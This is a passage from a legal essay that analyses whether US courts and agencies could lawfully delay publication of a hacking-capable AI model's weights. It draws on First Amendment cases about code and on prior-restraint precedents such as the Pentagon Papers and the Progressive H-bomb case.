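Prosecutors could also act before the upload, because conspiring to break section 842(p) and attempting to give material support are themselves crimes. A judge can issue an arrest or search warrant within hours. But prosecutors would need probable cause to believe that the laboratory's staff had the required knowledge or intent, and in the example they have none. A 1980 law also restricts searches for material that somebody intends to publish, with exceptions for suspects and for preventing death or serious injury. A lawful search might also miss a copy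 of the weights.

Florida's dispute with OpenAI shows the difference between punishing a company and stopping it, because the state's criminal investigation did not itself require OpenAI to stop anything. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a university shooting, which he called "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. In September he proposed new criminal penalties for AI companies. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that later that month he asked a state court for an injunction to halt the company's development of models.

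Courts do not normally issue injunctions to prevent crimes, so the government would look for a statute that allows one. Section 177 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1990, lets it bring a civil action to stop a biological weapons offence, or the "preparation, solicitation, attempt, threat, or conspiracy" to commit one. Sections 229D and 2339B of the same title provide similar powers for chemical weapons and for support to terrorist organisations. In a civil action the government would not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and it could ask for a temporary restraining order the day it files.

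Section 177 would not apply to the software-attacking model. If the model could help make a virus, the government might call its publication "preparation" for a biological weapon. The laboratory would answer that it is not preparing to make one, and that the section covers preparation for the crime in section 175, which requires knowledge and a weapons purpose. The government would therefore have a lower standard of proof in a civil action but would still have difficulty showing intent. It would also have to overcome the presumption against prior restraints to get an order against publishing. The section would be more useful against a known group that had downloaded the model and begun to order laboratory equipment. A judge could stop that group within hours, but the weights would remain available to everyone else.

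## Whether model weights count as speech

Whichever statute the government used, an American laboratory would argue that an order against publication violates the First Amendment. That defence depends on whether publishing weights is speech, which no court has decided. Courts have ruled on whether other files that make machines do things count as speech, beginning with encryption programs in the 1990s.

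### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the export rules required a licence to send encryption programs abroad or post them online. Three people challenged the rules.

In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export the book *Applied Cryptography* and a disk of the source code printed in it. The Department allowed the book but classed the disk as a munition. In 1996, in *Karn v. State Department*, a federal judge in Washington, DC, assumed that source code was speech but upheld the decision because officials were concerned with what the disk could do abroad, not with the ideas on it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without ruling on that reasoning, after the Commerce Department had taken over encryption exports.

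Daniel Bernstein had more success challenging the encryption export rules. His main victory came on August 25, 1997, when Judge Marilyn Patel found the rules an unconstitutional prior restraint, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with her. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. She relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and to review each other's work. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool.

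The Ninth Circuit panel expressed no opinion on whether object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is protected, because it had no evidence of anyone using object code to communicate. Judge Krause makes this clear in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a ruling on gun files. Mark and Scher, however, write that the court declined to protect object code.

Fletcher's opinion is no longer precedent, because in September 1999 Chief Judge Hug withdrew it and ordered a rehearing of *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* before a larger panel. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Judges still cite the opinion for its reasoning, but it does not bind the courts in California, where many AI laboratories are based.

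Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export the printed first chapter of his textbook, but he would have needed a licence to export an electronic copy containing controlled software, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The court, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. It also said that courts should consider what a program does when deciding whether the government may restrict it, and that they should apply intermediate scrutiny. Because the export rules had changed, the court sent the case back without applying that test.

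*Junger* is still binding in those four states. None of the three cases produced a final appeals ruling on whether the government could require a licence to publish encryption code.

### DVD and gun files

Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York treated both source code and object code as speech when one programmer passes them to another, since some programmers can understand either. It still upheld an order forbidding Corley to post DeCSS, because the law targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc.

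The court also said that instructions a person gives to a computer are never speech under the First Amendment. A program's messages to its user may be speech, but only if the user has to think about them, and clicking a button is not enough.

The appeals court in Washington, DC, heard a challenge to the same copyright law in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022). The government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, but won under intermediate scrutiny (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, *Intentionally Unintentional*, 2025).

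Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. Its first lawsuit, against the State Department, settled before any court finally resolved the First Amendment question, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a 2026 law journal post. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. The company sued again and argued that all computer code is speech.

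On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected that argument. Judge Krause wrote that "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside the First Amendment. Anyone who claims the amendment's protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what, if anything, the code communicates.

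Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score, because playing music is always expressive and a score cannot carry out a purely practical task. She added that laws against distributing ransomware do not violate the First Amendment merely because somebody wrote the code.

The court did not decide whether the gun files were speech because the company's complaint had not explained what most of the files were or how people used them, and the company had declined a chance to add those facts. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interpreted the decision as improving technology companies' prospects because it confirmed that code can be protected.

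The ruling is less encouraging for a laboratory in a hurry. Two weeks later, a federal judge in Florida adopted the same test in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and denied temporary relief because the pleadings lacked the necessary facts. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), written by Defense Distributed's lawyers, cites this decision as evidence that the test is spreading. Under that test, the laboratory in the 72-hour example could not just argue that code is speech, and by Tuesday or Wednesday it would need sworn statements from people who use weights to communicate or learn something.

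### The case against treating weights as speech

Rozenshtein argues that people use weights to instruct machines and cannot read them. He draws on the law professor Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*. Kerr argues that the best way to explain how a new padlock works is to hand somebody the padlock, but that this does not make the padlock speech. In his view, if an object became speech by conveying information about itself, everything would be speech. Rozenshtein would protect code only where people use it more to communicate than to make something happen. He admits there is no clear dividing line, but thinks weights are well on the unprotected side.

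Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably covers a model's training and inference algorithms but not its weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable languages such as Python, teach them in graduate courses and discuss them with each other, whereas nobody discusses billions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design may be expressive even though its lift shafts and fire exits are not. They acknowledge the objection that a language model is harder to divide in this way, because its function is to produce language.

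A computer sets model weights during training; nobody writes them. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare that weights fail both parts of the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which looks for an intention to convey a particular message and an audience likely to understand it. But the Court said in *Hurley* (1995), a case about a parade, that protected expression does not need a narrow, easily stated message, and it has long protected music without words.

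The government could also cite a line of cases about navigation charts that Krause found helpful. In one, an appeals court considered a book about mushrooms pure thought and expression, but compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, a product that people rely on to do a job. Most people who download weights also want a working product. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise describes sharing weights as conduct, and distinguishes the weights from the model's outputs, in which listeners may have rights.

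### The case for treating them as speech

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, disputes the premise that weights are instructions. He points out that computer scientists distinguish algorithms, which tell a machine what to do, from the data they operate on. In his view, a language model's weights are data that represent a huge collection of human speech.

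Paradis also finds human judgment in how developers make model weights. People choose the training material and decide how much each part should count. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, and Paradis sees no reason for the rule to change when the compilation is turned into a model.

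Paradis responds to the objection that people cannot read weights by comparing them to a CD or a digital photograph, which is also a set of numbers that nobody can understand without a decoder. The comparison is limited because a CD player reproduces a recording that somebody chose to make, whereas a model produces new text that its developer has never seen. Paradis accepts that models transform their sources far more than a CD does, but says existing doctrine gives no reason why that should matter.

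His distinction between data and instructions would probably not be enough to establish that weights are speech in the Third Circuit. Defense Distributed argued there that its files were protected because they were information, and Krause answered that conveying information does not by itself make something speech. The argument from editorial judgment is stronger against some restrictions than others. If officials banned a model for its political slant, they would be suppressing its developer's choices about what it should express. In the 72-hour example, they object to the model's ability to break into computers, which expresses little if any opinion.

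The laboratory might have a stronger argument if it showed how researchers use weights, since Fletcher protected encryption code because of evidence about how scientists used it. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that people cannot read weights, because leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin to understand a medium-sized model. The same example shows that scientists examine weights to learn how models work. Publishing weights with a paper also lets others check the paper's claims.

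Rozenshtein answers that even if scientific data is protected, most people use weights to run a model, not to study it. Under Krause's test, the result might therefore depend on the recipient. The laboratory would be communicating with a researcher who studies the model's internals, but only supplying a tool to someone who wants help with programming. Officials could weaken the research argument by letting the laboratory share the weights privately with researchers during the pause.

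### AI output and the right to receive it

The laboratory could also rely on the rights of people who want to run the model. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes even if it has no human speaker, because the public has a right to receive information. It cites *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home. Corbin Barthold is a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes most regulation of AI output.

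Barthold expects the government to reply that people have a right only to the information that remains after it regulates the company. He answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court struck down a law that held a bookseller responsible for an obscene book in his shop. A seller responsible for every book would stock fewer, so the public would lose access to lawful ones. A ban on publishing a model's weights would similarly keep users from harmless text they could get only from that model.

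Atkinson and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model has no intention to communicate, so its output is not speech and users have little or no right to receive it. They cite a 1983 case in which an appeals court refused to consider whether a city had violated a talking cat's freedom of speech. They accept that output may be protected when a developer directs a model to produce something specific. Mark and Scher take a middle position, arguing that text people create with a model is probably protected as their own speech, amplified by the model.

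A trial judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother had sued a chatbot company after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. The judge let the case continue, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Barthold thinks this was plainly wrong. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

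A ruling that AI output is speech would not settle whether weights are speech too. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein describe AI systems as tools for expression, which receive some First Amendment protection but less than speech itself. A judge might protect users against a law controlling what models may tell them, yet allow officials to delay the release of one model's weights for three weeks while dozens of other models remained available.

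### How a judge would choose a test

If weights are not speech and nobody's right to receive information is affected, the laboratory would have to rely on the statutes or on a separate claim such as retaliation. If the First Amendment applies, the judge would next consider why officials want to stop the release.

An order aimed at what the weights do would face intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*. The government has a good argument for that test in the 72-hour example, because attack software damages a computer without informing or persuading anybody. The argument is weaker for a model that teaches a novice to make a virus. That danger comes from information a person reads and follows, so an order to prevent it looks more like a restriction on content, which would trigger strict scrutiny. The laboratory in the 72-hour example would argue that its order also restricts content, because its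 model writes attacks as text that researchers also read to repair software.

### Applying strict scrutiny

Protecting hospitals, banks and power stations from attack is a compelling interest, so the parties would mainly disagree about whether a less restrictive measure would work. The laboratory could offer to give software companies early access so that they can repair the flaws. An order that named one model, lasted three weeks and ended sooner if the companies finished their repairs would be hard to distinguish from this offer, but one that applied "until further notice", like the June letter to Anthropic, would be much harder to defend. The laboratory could also offer to remove the hacking ability before release, but this would help it only if it could show that users could not restore the ability with further training.

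The foreign laboratory is the government's biggest problem under this test. If it publishes a model of similar strength on Thursday, attackers can use that one, and the American laboratory will argue that blocking its own release achieves nothing. The order would probably fail unless officials could show that they could also delay the foreign release, or that the American model was considerably more dangerous. Paradis notes that restrictions on speech for national security have sometimes survived strict scrutiny, but a judge would still expect the order to prevent the harm it was meant to address.

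### Applying the *O'Brien* test

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) because the government needed people to keep their cards for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Under the test from that case, a restriction must be within the government's constitutional power and further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression. It also must not restrict expression more than is essential to further that interest.

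The government would have to show that a statute authorises its order, so a judge who agreed with the laboratory about the published exclusion might never reach the rest of the test. Preventing attacks is clearly an important interest, but a judge who did reach the rest would also require the government to show that the order would directly reduce a real harm. The laboratory's own tests would help the government show this.

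Officials' emails and memoranda could show whether their purpose was unrelated to expression. Evidence that they wanted to punish the laboratory for its politics would seriously weaken the government's case. If officials had discussed only attacks on software in these records, the government would probably meet this requirement.

Although the test uses the word "essential", the Supreme Court does not require the government to choose the least restrictive measure. A laboratory barred from publishing weights could still publish its paper, source code and test results, and let people use the model on its own servers. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare this restriction to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which would be lawful even though it would temporarily stop protesters from burning effigies.

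The foreign release would matter less under the *O'Brien* test than under strict scrutiny, though the government would still have to explain what good a delay would do. The court upheld the order against Corley even though DeCSS was already widely available online. A three-week order would therefore probably pass the test if a statute covered it. The laboratory could still argue separately that the order is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional.

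### What would settle the question

Only the Supreme Court can settle the question for the whole country, and it may soon take a case about code. In August 2026, Defense Distributed asked the Court to review the Third Circuit's decision. The docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court requested a response from New Jersey, which filed its opposition on November 25.

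The company wants the Court to adopt the approach in *Junger*, under which the First Amendment covers code that communicates, and what the code does matters only in deciding whether the government can justify restricting it. Blackman and Flores compare this with incitement and threats, which courts analyse as speech even though they can cause harm. A ruling for the company would help developers, but the government could still deny that weights communicate anything. The Court could also decline review, or decide only the company's other complaint, that a Texas court should have heard the case.

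A challenge to an order against publishing a particular model's weights would better test whether weights count as speech, if it included evidence of how researchers and others use them. The developer would have to keep litigating after the emergency had passed. The encryption cases lost their importance when the government changed its rules, and the Legion LegalTech suit ended after Commerce lifted its order. A three-week pause would also expire long before an appeal. Courts can decide an expired dispute if it is likely to recur and too brief for ordinary review, but the developer would have to persuade them that it was likely to face another such order.

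A lasting rule would avoid that problem. If BIS amended section 734.7 to keep some published weights under export control, a researcher who wanted to post a modified model could challenge the amendment while it was in force. Bernstein and Junger both brought such cases, and their academic work gave the judges clear examples of people communicating through code.

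## Court orders against publication, from the Pentagon Papers to the H-bomb article

If weights are speech, a court order against publishing them is a prior restraint, and judges would evaluate it using precedents about newspapers and magazines. The two best-known national security cases are from the 1970s. The government failed to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers in 1971, and in 1979 it blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb for six months before dropping the case.

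### The presumption and its wartime exception

In the autumn of 1927, Jay Near's newspaper, the *Saturday Press*, accused Minneapolis officials of letting a gangster run the city's gambling and bootlegging, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota*. A judge shut the paper down under a 1925 Minnesota law that allowed judges to close a "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4 in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication. Officials who thought a newspaper had libelled them could sue it afterwards.

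Hughes allowed for exceptional cases. He wrote that nobody would doubt that a government could, in wartime, prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". The Court did not need this remark to decide Near's case, but later judges have built on it. In the troopship example, the enemy is already looking for the ship and needs only one fact to find it, and the need for secrecy ends when the ship reaches port.

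### The Pentagon Papers

On Sunday, June 13, 1971, the *New York Times* began publishing extracts from a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The government protested by telegram on Monday, and on Tuesday it obtained a temporary order against the newspaper. Judge Murray Gurfein heard the case on June 18 and ruled for the *Times* the next day, but higher courts kept the restraint in place during the appeals. The *Washington Post* had begun publishing its own extracts. The judge in the government's case against the *Post* began hearing evidence at 8 a.m. on June 21 and ruled for the newspaper before 5 p.m.

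On June 30, 1971, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for both newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. In its joint opinion, the Court said little more than that the government had not met its heavy burden. Each of the nine justices also wrote a separate opinion, so no detailed test had a majority.

Judges and scholars have mostly adopted Justice Potter Stewart's test, although only Justice Byron White joined his opinion. Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Stewart and White both thought that publishing some of the documents would be harmful, so even serious harm is not enough to meet this test. Justice William Brennan would have required proof, even for a temporary order, that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like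 the loss of a troopship at sea. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would not have allowed any injunction against the press.

Five of the six justices in the majority also emphasised that no statute authorised the injunction. The government relied instead on the President's powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that Congress had considered forbidding such publications in 1917 and 1957 and had refused both times. He wrote that a court should not use its contempt power to forbid what Congress had declined to make illegal. White objected to an injunction "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization", which suggests that a suitable statute might have changed his vote. Stewart said only that the courts would have to decide whether such a law was constitutional.

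The dissenters complained about the haste. Justice John Harlan noted that the parties' briefs had reached the Court less than two hours before the argument. He would have limited judges to checking that the dispute concerned foreign relations and that the Secretary of State or Defense had personally concluded that disclosure would do irreparable harm. Officials seeking an order in the 72-hour case would be wise to have a sworn statement from a cabinet secretary ready by Tuesday. Under the majority's approach, they would also need evidence to support it.

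### The H-bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training and no security clearance, spent about six months working out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He read published material, interviewed government employees and visited weapons plants with official permission. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish his article to show that nuclear secrecy was futile and prevented public debate.

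On February 27, 1979, the editors sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The Department concluded that much of it was Restricted Data, nuclear information that the law treats as secret from its creation, and offered to help rewrite those passages. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly got a restraining order. The government sued the next day. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, heard both sides and issued the order on March 9. On March 26 he replaced it with a preliminary injunction, which lasts until a court decides the case.

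The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which bans disclosing Restricted Data and provides for injunctions. The magazine argued that anyone could find the same information in public sources. The government answered that some of it had never been public, and that a writer could create a dangerous secret by combining scattered facts. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described. Warren agreed that the article contained ideas that were vital to the bomb and that he could not find in public sources.

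Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home from the article, since that takes heavy industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He saw a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct later.

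Warren said the Pentagon Papers differed from Morland's article because they were historical, between three and twenty years old, and the most important difference was that a specific statute covered the article. He also ruled that the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute, which is hard to reconcile with the opinions of White and Marshall.

Warren's findings suggest that the government had not met Stewart's test, although he said it had. He found that the article could help some country build a bomb faster, not that it surely and immediately would. In effect, he let the size of the possible disaster make up for doubt about whether it would happen. Officials would want a judge to reason the same way about a dangerous model. The laboratory would reply that this reasoning would let the government suppress almost anything by describing a large enough catastrophe.

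### How the case collapsed

The injunction bound the magazine and its staff, but other people could still investigate the bomb. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found government reports on hydrogen-bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. On June 15 the judge still refused to lift the injunction, because the government had released the reports by mistake. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* also published an article about the bomb. Later that month Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that the injunction barred him from even saying whether the *Sentinel*'s article was accurate.

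Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, had also worked out a design and described it in a letter to a senator. In September the government got a restraining order to stop the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper, from printing the letter. But on September 16 another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published it with a diagram and a list of the bomb's main parts. The government then dropped its cases against both the *Daily Californian* and *The Progressive*. On October 1 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), and Morland's article appeared in the magazine's November issue.

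The case therefore has little legal authority. Mark and Scher write that it does not bind courts outside its original jurisdiction, but because it was a trial judge's ruling, it does not bind other judges within that jurisdiction either. Warren relied on written statements, without hearing the experts cross-examined, and decided only that the government was likely to win. No appeals court reviewed his reasoning. The government's lawyers could cite the ruling in the 72-hour case, but a judge would be free to ignore it. The practical result is more encouraging for officials, because the ruling delayed an article for half a year even though it might well have failed on appeal.

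### What the government would have to prove about a model

Officials would first have to show what law the publication would break. In the H-bomb case in 1979, they had a statute that covered the information and let them ask for an injunction. For weights, they would probably claim that the laboratory was about to violate the export rules, which is doubtful because those rules exclude published material. They might also cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court required no specific statute to uphold an injunction against a railway strike that was blocking the mail and interstate commerce. But Justices Harlan and Marshall knew of *Debs* when they considered the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, and neither thought it had settled whether the government could sue to stop a publication. Without a statute that clearly covers weights, the government would be closer to its position in the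 Pentagon Papers case than in the H-bomb case.

The government would then have to prove that the model is dangerous. The American laboratory's own tests would help, but a judge would want to know how often the model's attacks succeed, whether they work against real systems with active defenders, and how much skill and computing power the user needs. Evidence about attacks on hospitals and power stations would count for more than evidence about bank fraud, because most financial losses can be repaired but deaths cannot.

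The laboratory would argue that any damage is indirect because a criminal has to choose to use the model. That cannot be a complete answer, because printing a ship's sailing date also does harm only if an enemy acts on it, and Hughes did not require the government to identify the submarine. Attackers constantly look for weaknesses in hospital computers, so officials could plausibly say that some attackers would use the model within days. This would be stronger evidence of immediate harm than Warren had, since a country that read Morland's article would still have needed a long time to build a bomb.

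Officials would also have to show what this model adds to those already available. In June, Anthropic answered the government's claims about Fable by reporting that its much weaker Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration attack. A similar comparison could defeat a request for an injunction. The government should therefore run the same tests on the best published models before it goes to court. This testing might take much of Tuesday.

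### Why a capability differs from a fact

Courts developed these rules for documents, and a judge can read those and decide which passages are dangerous. In 1979 the government asked *The Progressive* to remove only certain technical material, and Judge Warren thought the magazine could make its political argument without it. Nobody can remove a model's hacking ability by deleting a few of its weights, so an order would have to cover the whole file, including the abilities useful to doctors, teachers and programmers. The laboratory could try to train the hacking ability out, but probably not within days, and users might be able to restore it.

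A capability also lasts longer than most military secrets. A ship's sailing date is harmless once the ship has arrived, but a model can look for new software flaws even after companies repair every flaw the laboratory has found. This makes it difficult to say when an order should end. Officials could defend a three-week pause to repair a known list of flaws, but if they feared the model's general ability, the same argument would justify repeated extensions.

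Other differences favour the government. Morland's readers would have needed factories and expert staff to use what he told them, whereas someone who downloads a model needs only a rented computer, and the model can do much of the expert work. Warren also accepted that delay can be valuable even if other countries would eventually learn the secret. That argument is stronger for software than for the hydrogen bomb, because defenders can use a few weeks to repair the flaws but could not use them to make a city safe from the bomb.

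### Why spread elsewhere defeats an order

Judges are reluctant to issue orders that would achieve nothing. In 1971, Justice Douglas pointed out that many copies of the Pentagon Papers were already in circulation. Justice White doubted that an injunction against the two newspapers could prevent the damage, since much of it had already happened. In the H-bomb case, the government dropped its case after one newspaper with no connection to *The Progressive* printed Hansen's letter.

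Publication by the foreign laboratory could have the same effect on an order against the American one. If a judge restrained the American release on Wednesday and the foreign laboratory published an equally capable model at noon on Thursday, the American laboratory could ask the judge that afternoon to lift the order.

If somebody leaked the American laboratory's own weights, the result might depend on how far they had spread. Warren did not think a few copies on a library shelf made a secret public, and a judge might likewise keep an order in force if one copy had appeared briefly on an obscure server. Once people were sharing the file by torrent, the order would restrain only the laboratory. It might even forbid the laboratory to say whether a leaked copy was genuine, much as Knoll could not comment on the *Sentinel*'s article. People trying to defend themselves would want to know whether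 it was.

### How a court handles secret evidence

The government may have evidence it does not want to reveal, such as intelligence about who plans to use the model or details of unrepaired flaws. Judges can read such material privately and keep it under seal, as they did in both cases. Brennan wrote in 1971 that if the executive branch wants a court's help, it must let the judge examine the basis for its claims.

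In the H-bomb case, the magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read the secret filings. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. Their lawyers therefore could not tell them what the government was saying about their article. The magazine also had trouble finding experts, since most people who understood hydrogen bombs worked for the government. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at a government laboratory, eventually disputed the official account. Letters on the case posted by the Federation of American Scientists (2002) include one sent to Bethe in April 1979 that remained classified until May 2001.

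An AI laboratory would be better able to defend itself because it employs people who understand the model, and it could repeat the government's tests if it knew what they were. But a judge cannot assess weights by reading them, and few judges could tell a good test of hacking ability from a bad one. The court could appoint its own expert, although Judge Warren rejected that idea in the H-bomb case because he expected it only to add to the conflicting opinions. Under a short deadline, the judge might have to choose between two sets of sworn statements.

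The government can also reveal a secret by going to court to protect it. In April 1979 scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory, complained that official statements in the case had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was right. An order against an AI model would likewise show attackers which model the government fears most. This would add little harm in the 72-hour case, because the AI laboratory has already announced what its model can do.

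### How quickly a restraining order can take effect

The orders of 1971 and 1979 show that a court can act within a day. In the 72-hour case, government lawyers could file on Tuesday morning and have a temporary restraining order that evening. They would have to show, at a minimum, that the laboratory would otherwise cause irreparable harm and that they had a good chance of winning. Private parties who seek such an order must usually put up money to cover the other side's losses if it turns out to be wrong, but federal court rules exempt the government.

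The government should notify the laboratory before the hearing. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), a Maryland court had stopped a white supremacist group's rally for ten days without any attempt to notify the group. The Supreme Court held the order invalid because judges should hear both sides before restraining speech if at all possible. With almost three days before the release, officials could hardly claim they had no time to notify the laboratory.

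An order issued without notice can last 14 days, and the judge can extend it once, for another 14 days, without the laboratory's consent. Courts often apply similar limits to orders issued after a short hearing. A total of 28 days is longer than the three-week pause officials want, so the government might get all the delay it needed without winning a preliminary injunction. Brennan wrote in 1971 that every temporary restraint on the newspapers had violated the First Amendment. But the Supreme Court itself had kept restraints in force for its last five days of deliberation, and a trial judge who feared a disaster would probably do the same.

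### The duty to obey an order that may be wrong

A laboratory that received a court order would have to obey it even if it was sure that the order violated the First Amendment.

In April 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders planned marches in Birmingham, Alabama. City officials got a state judge to forbid them to march without a permit, which the city had no intention of granting. The leaders marched anyway, on Good Friday and Easter Sunday, and the judge sentenced them to five days in jail for contempt of court. In *Walker v. Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the sentences five to four. The Court said the permit law raised serious constitutional questions, but that the marchers should have asked a court to lift the order before disobeying it.

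Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham*, the Court considered the Good Friday march again. Fred Shuttlesworth, a minister, had been convicted of marching without the permit the city ordinance required. The Court overturned his conviction because the ordinance gave officials too much discretion. He could disobey an unconstitutional licensing law and challenge it at trial, but he could not do the same with a judge's order.

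An AI laboratory that ignores a letter from BIS and uploads the weights can argue in its defence that BIS had no power to require a licence or that the requirement violated the First Amendment. It would take a serious risk, but it would go unpunished if the court agreed. If the laboratory ignores a restraining order, however, a judge can punish it for contempt even if an appeals court later rules that the order should not have been granted. Officials who doubted their legal authority would therefore have a strong reason to go to court before Thursday.

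A publisher that defies a court order can avoid a contempt conviction if the court had no jurisdiction or the order was transparently invalid. In 1985 the *Providence Journal* defied an order not to publish information from FBI surveillance of a reputed Mafia boss. A federal appeals court overturned the contempt conviction because the order was plainly unconstitutional. The full court later added that a publisher should first make a good-faith effort to get emergency relief from an appeals court, and may publish if it cannot get a timely answer. An order against publishing model weights would probably not count as transparently invalid, since no court has decided whether weights are speech. A laboratory would therefore have to appeal immediately and keep the weights offline while it waited.

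### Whether an export licence has the necessary safeguards

The government might prefer to require a licence and leave the laboratory to challenge the requirement. Mark and Scher distinguish this kind of "administrative" prior restraint from an outright ban, and think courts would accept it more readily if the licensing system had proper procedures.

The leading case on those procedures is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board before showing it. Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, and must prove in court that the First Amendment does not protect the film. Any restraint before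 the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation, and the court must decide promptly. Later cases also require standards clear enough to stop officials from granting and refusing licences as they please.

An ordinary export licence would fail most of these requirements:

| Safeguard | Export licence |
|---|---|
| Clear standards | BIS weighs national security and foreign policy case by case. Its June letter to Anthropic gave no standard for approval. |
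| A short, fixed deadline | BIS normally has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but some delays do not count, and the President has no deadline. |
| Government goes to court and proves its case | The applicant has to bring the lawsuit if BIS refuses. |
| Prompt decision by a judge | The export statute excludes most ordinary review of agency decisions, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. |

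The judges who ruled for Bernstein in the 1990s found similar defects in the licensing of encryption software. A 90-day wait would be especially hard to defend for a model, because competitors might overtake it before BIS decided.

The government could answer that *Freedman* does not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large events in its parks without those deadlines or a duty to sue, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. The city still needed adequate standards that a court could review. Officials would argue that a licence for weights is similar because it concerns what a model can do. Mark and Scher note, however, that testers usually measure a language model's dangerous abilities by examining the text it produces. A court might therefore decide that the licence depends on content.

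Good procedures might not make the licence requirement constitutional either. Brennan noted in 1971 that *Freedman* concerned obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, so a censor who followed the rules could lawfully ban an obscene film. If weights are protected speech, the government would need to justify blocking their publication, however quickly and fairly it decided. And if BIS used its letter to block the release with no real prospect of approval, a judge could treat the letter as an outright ban and apply Stewart's test.

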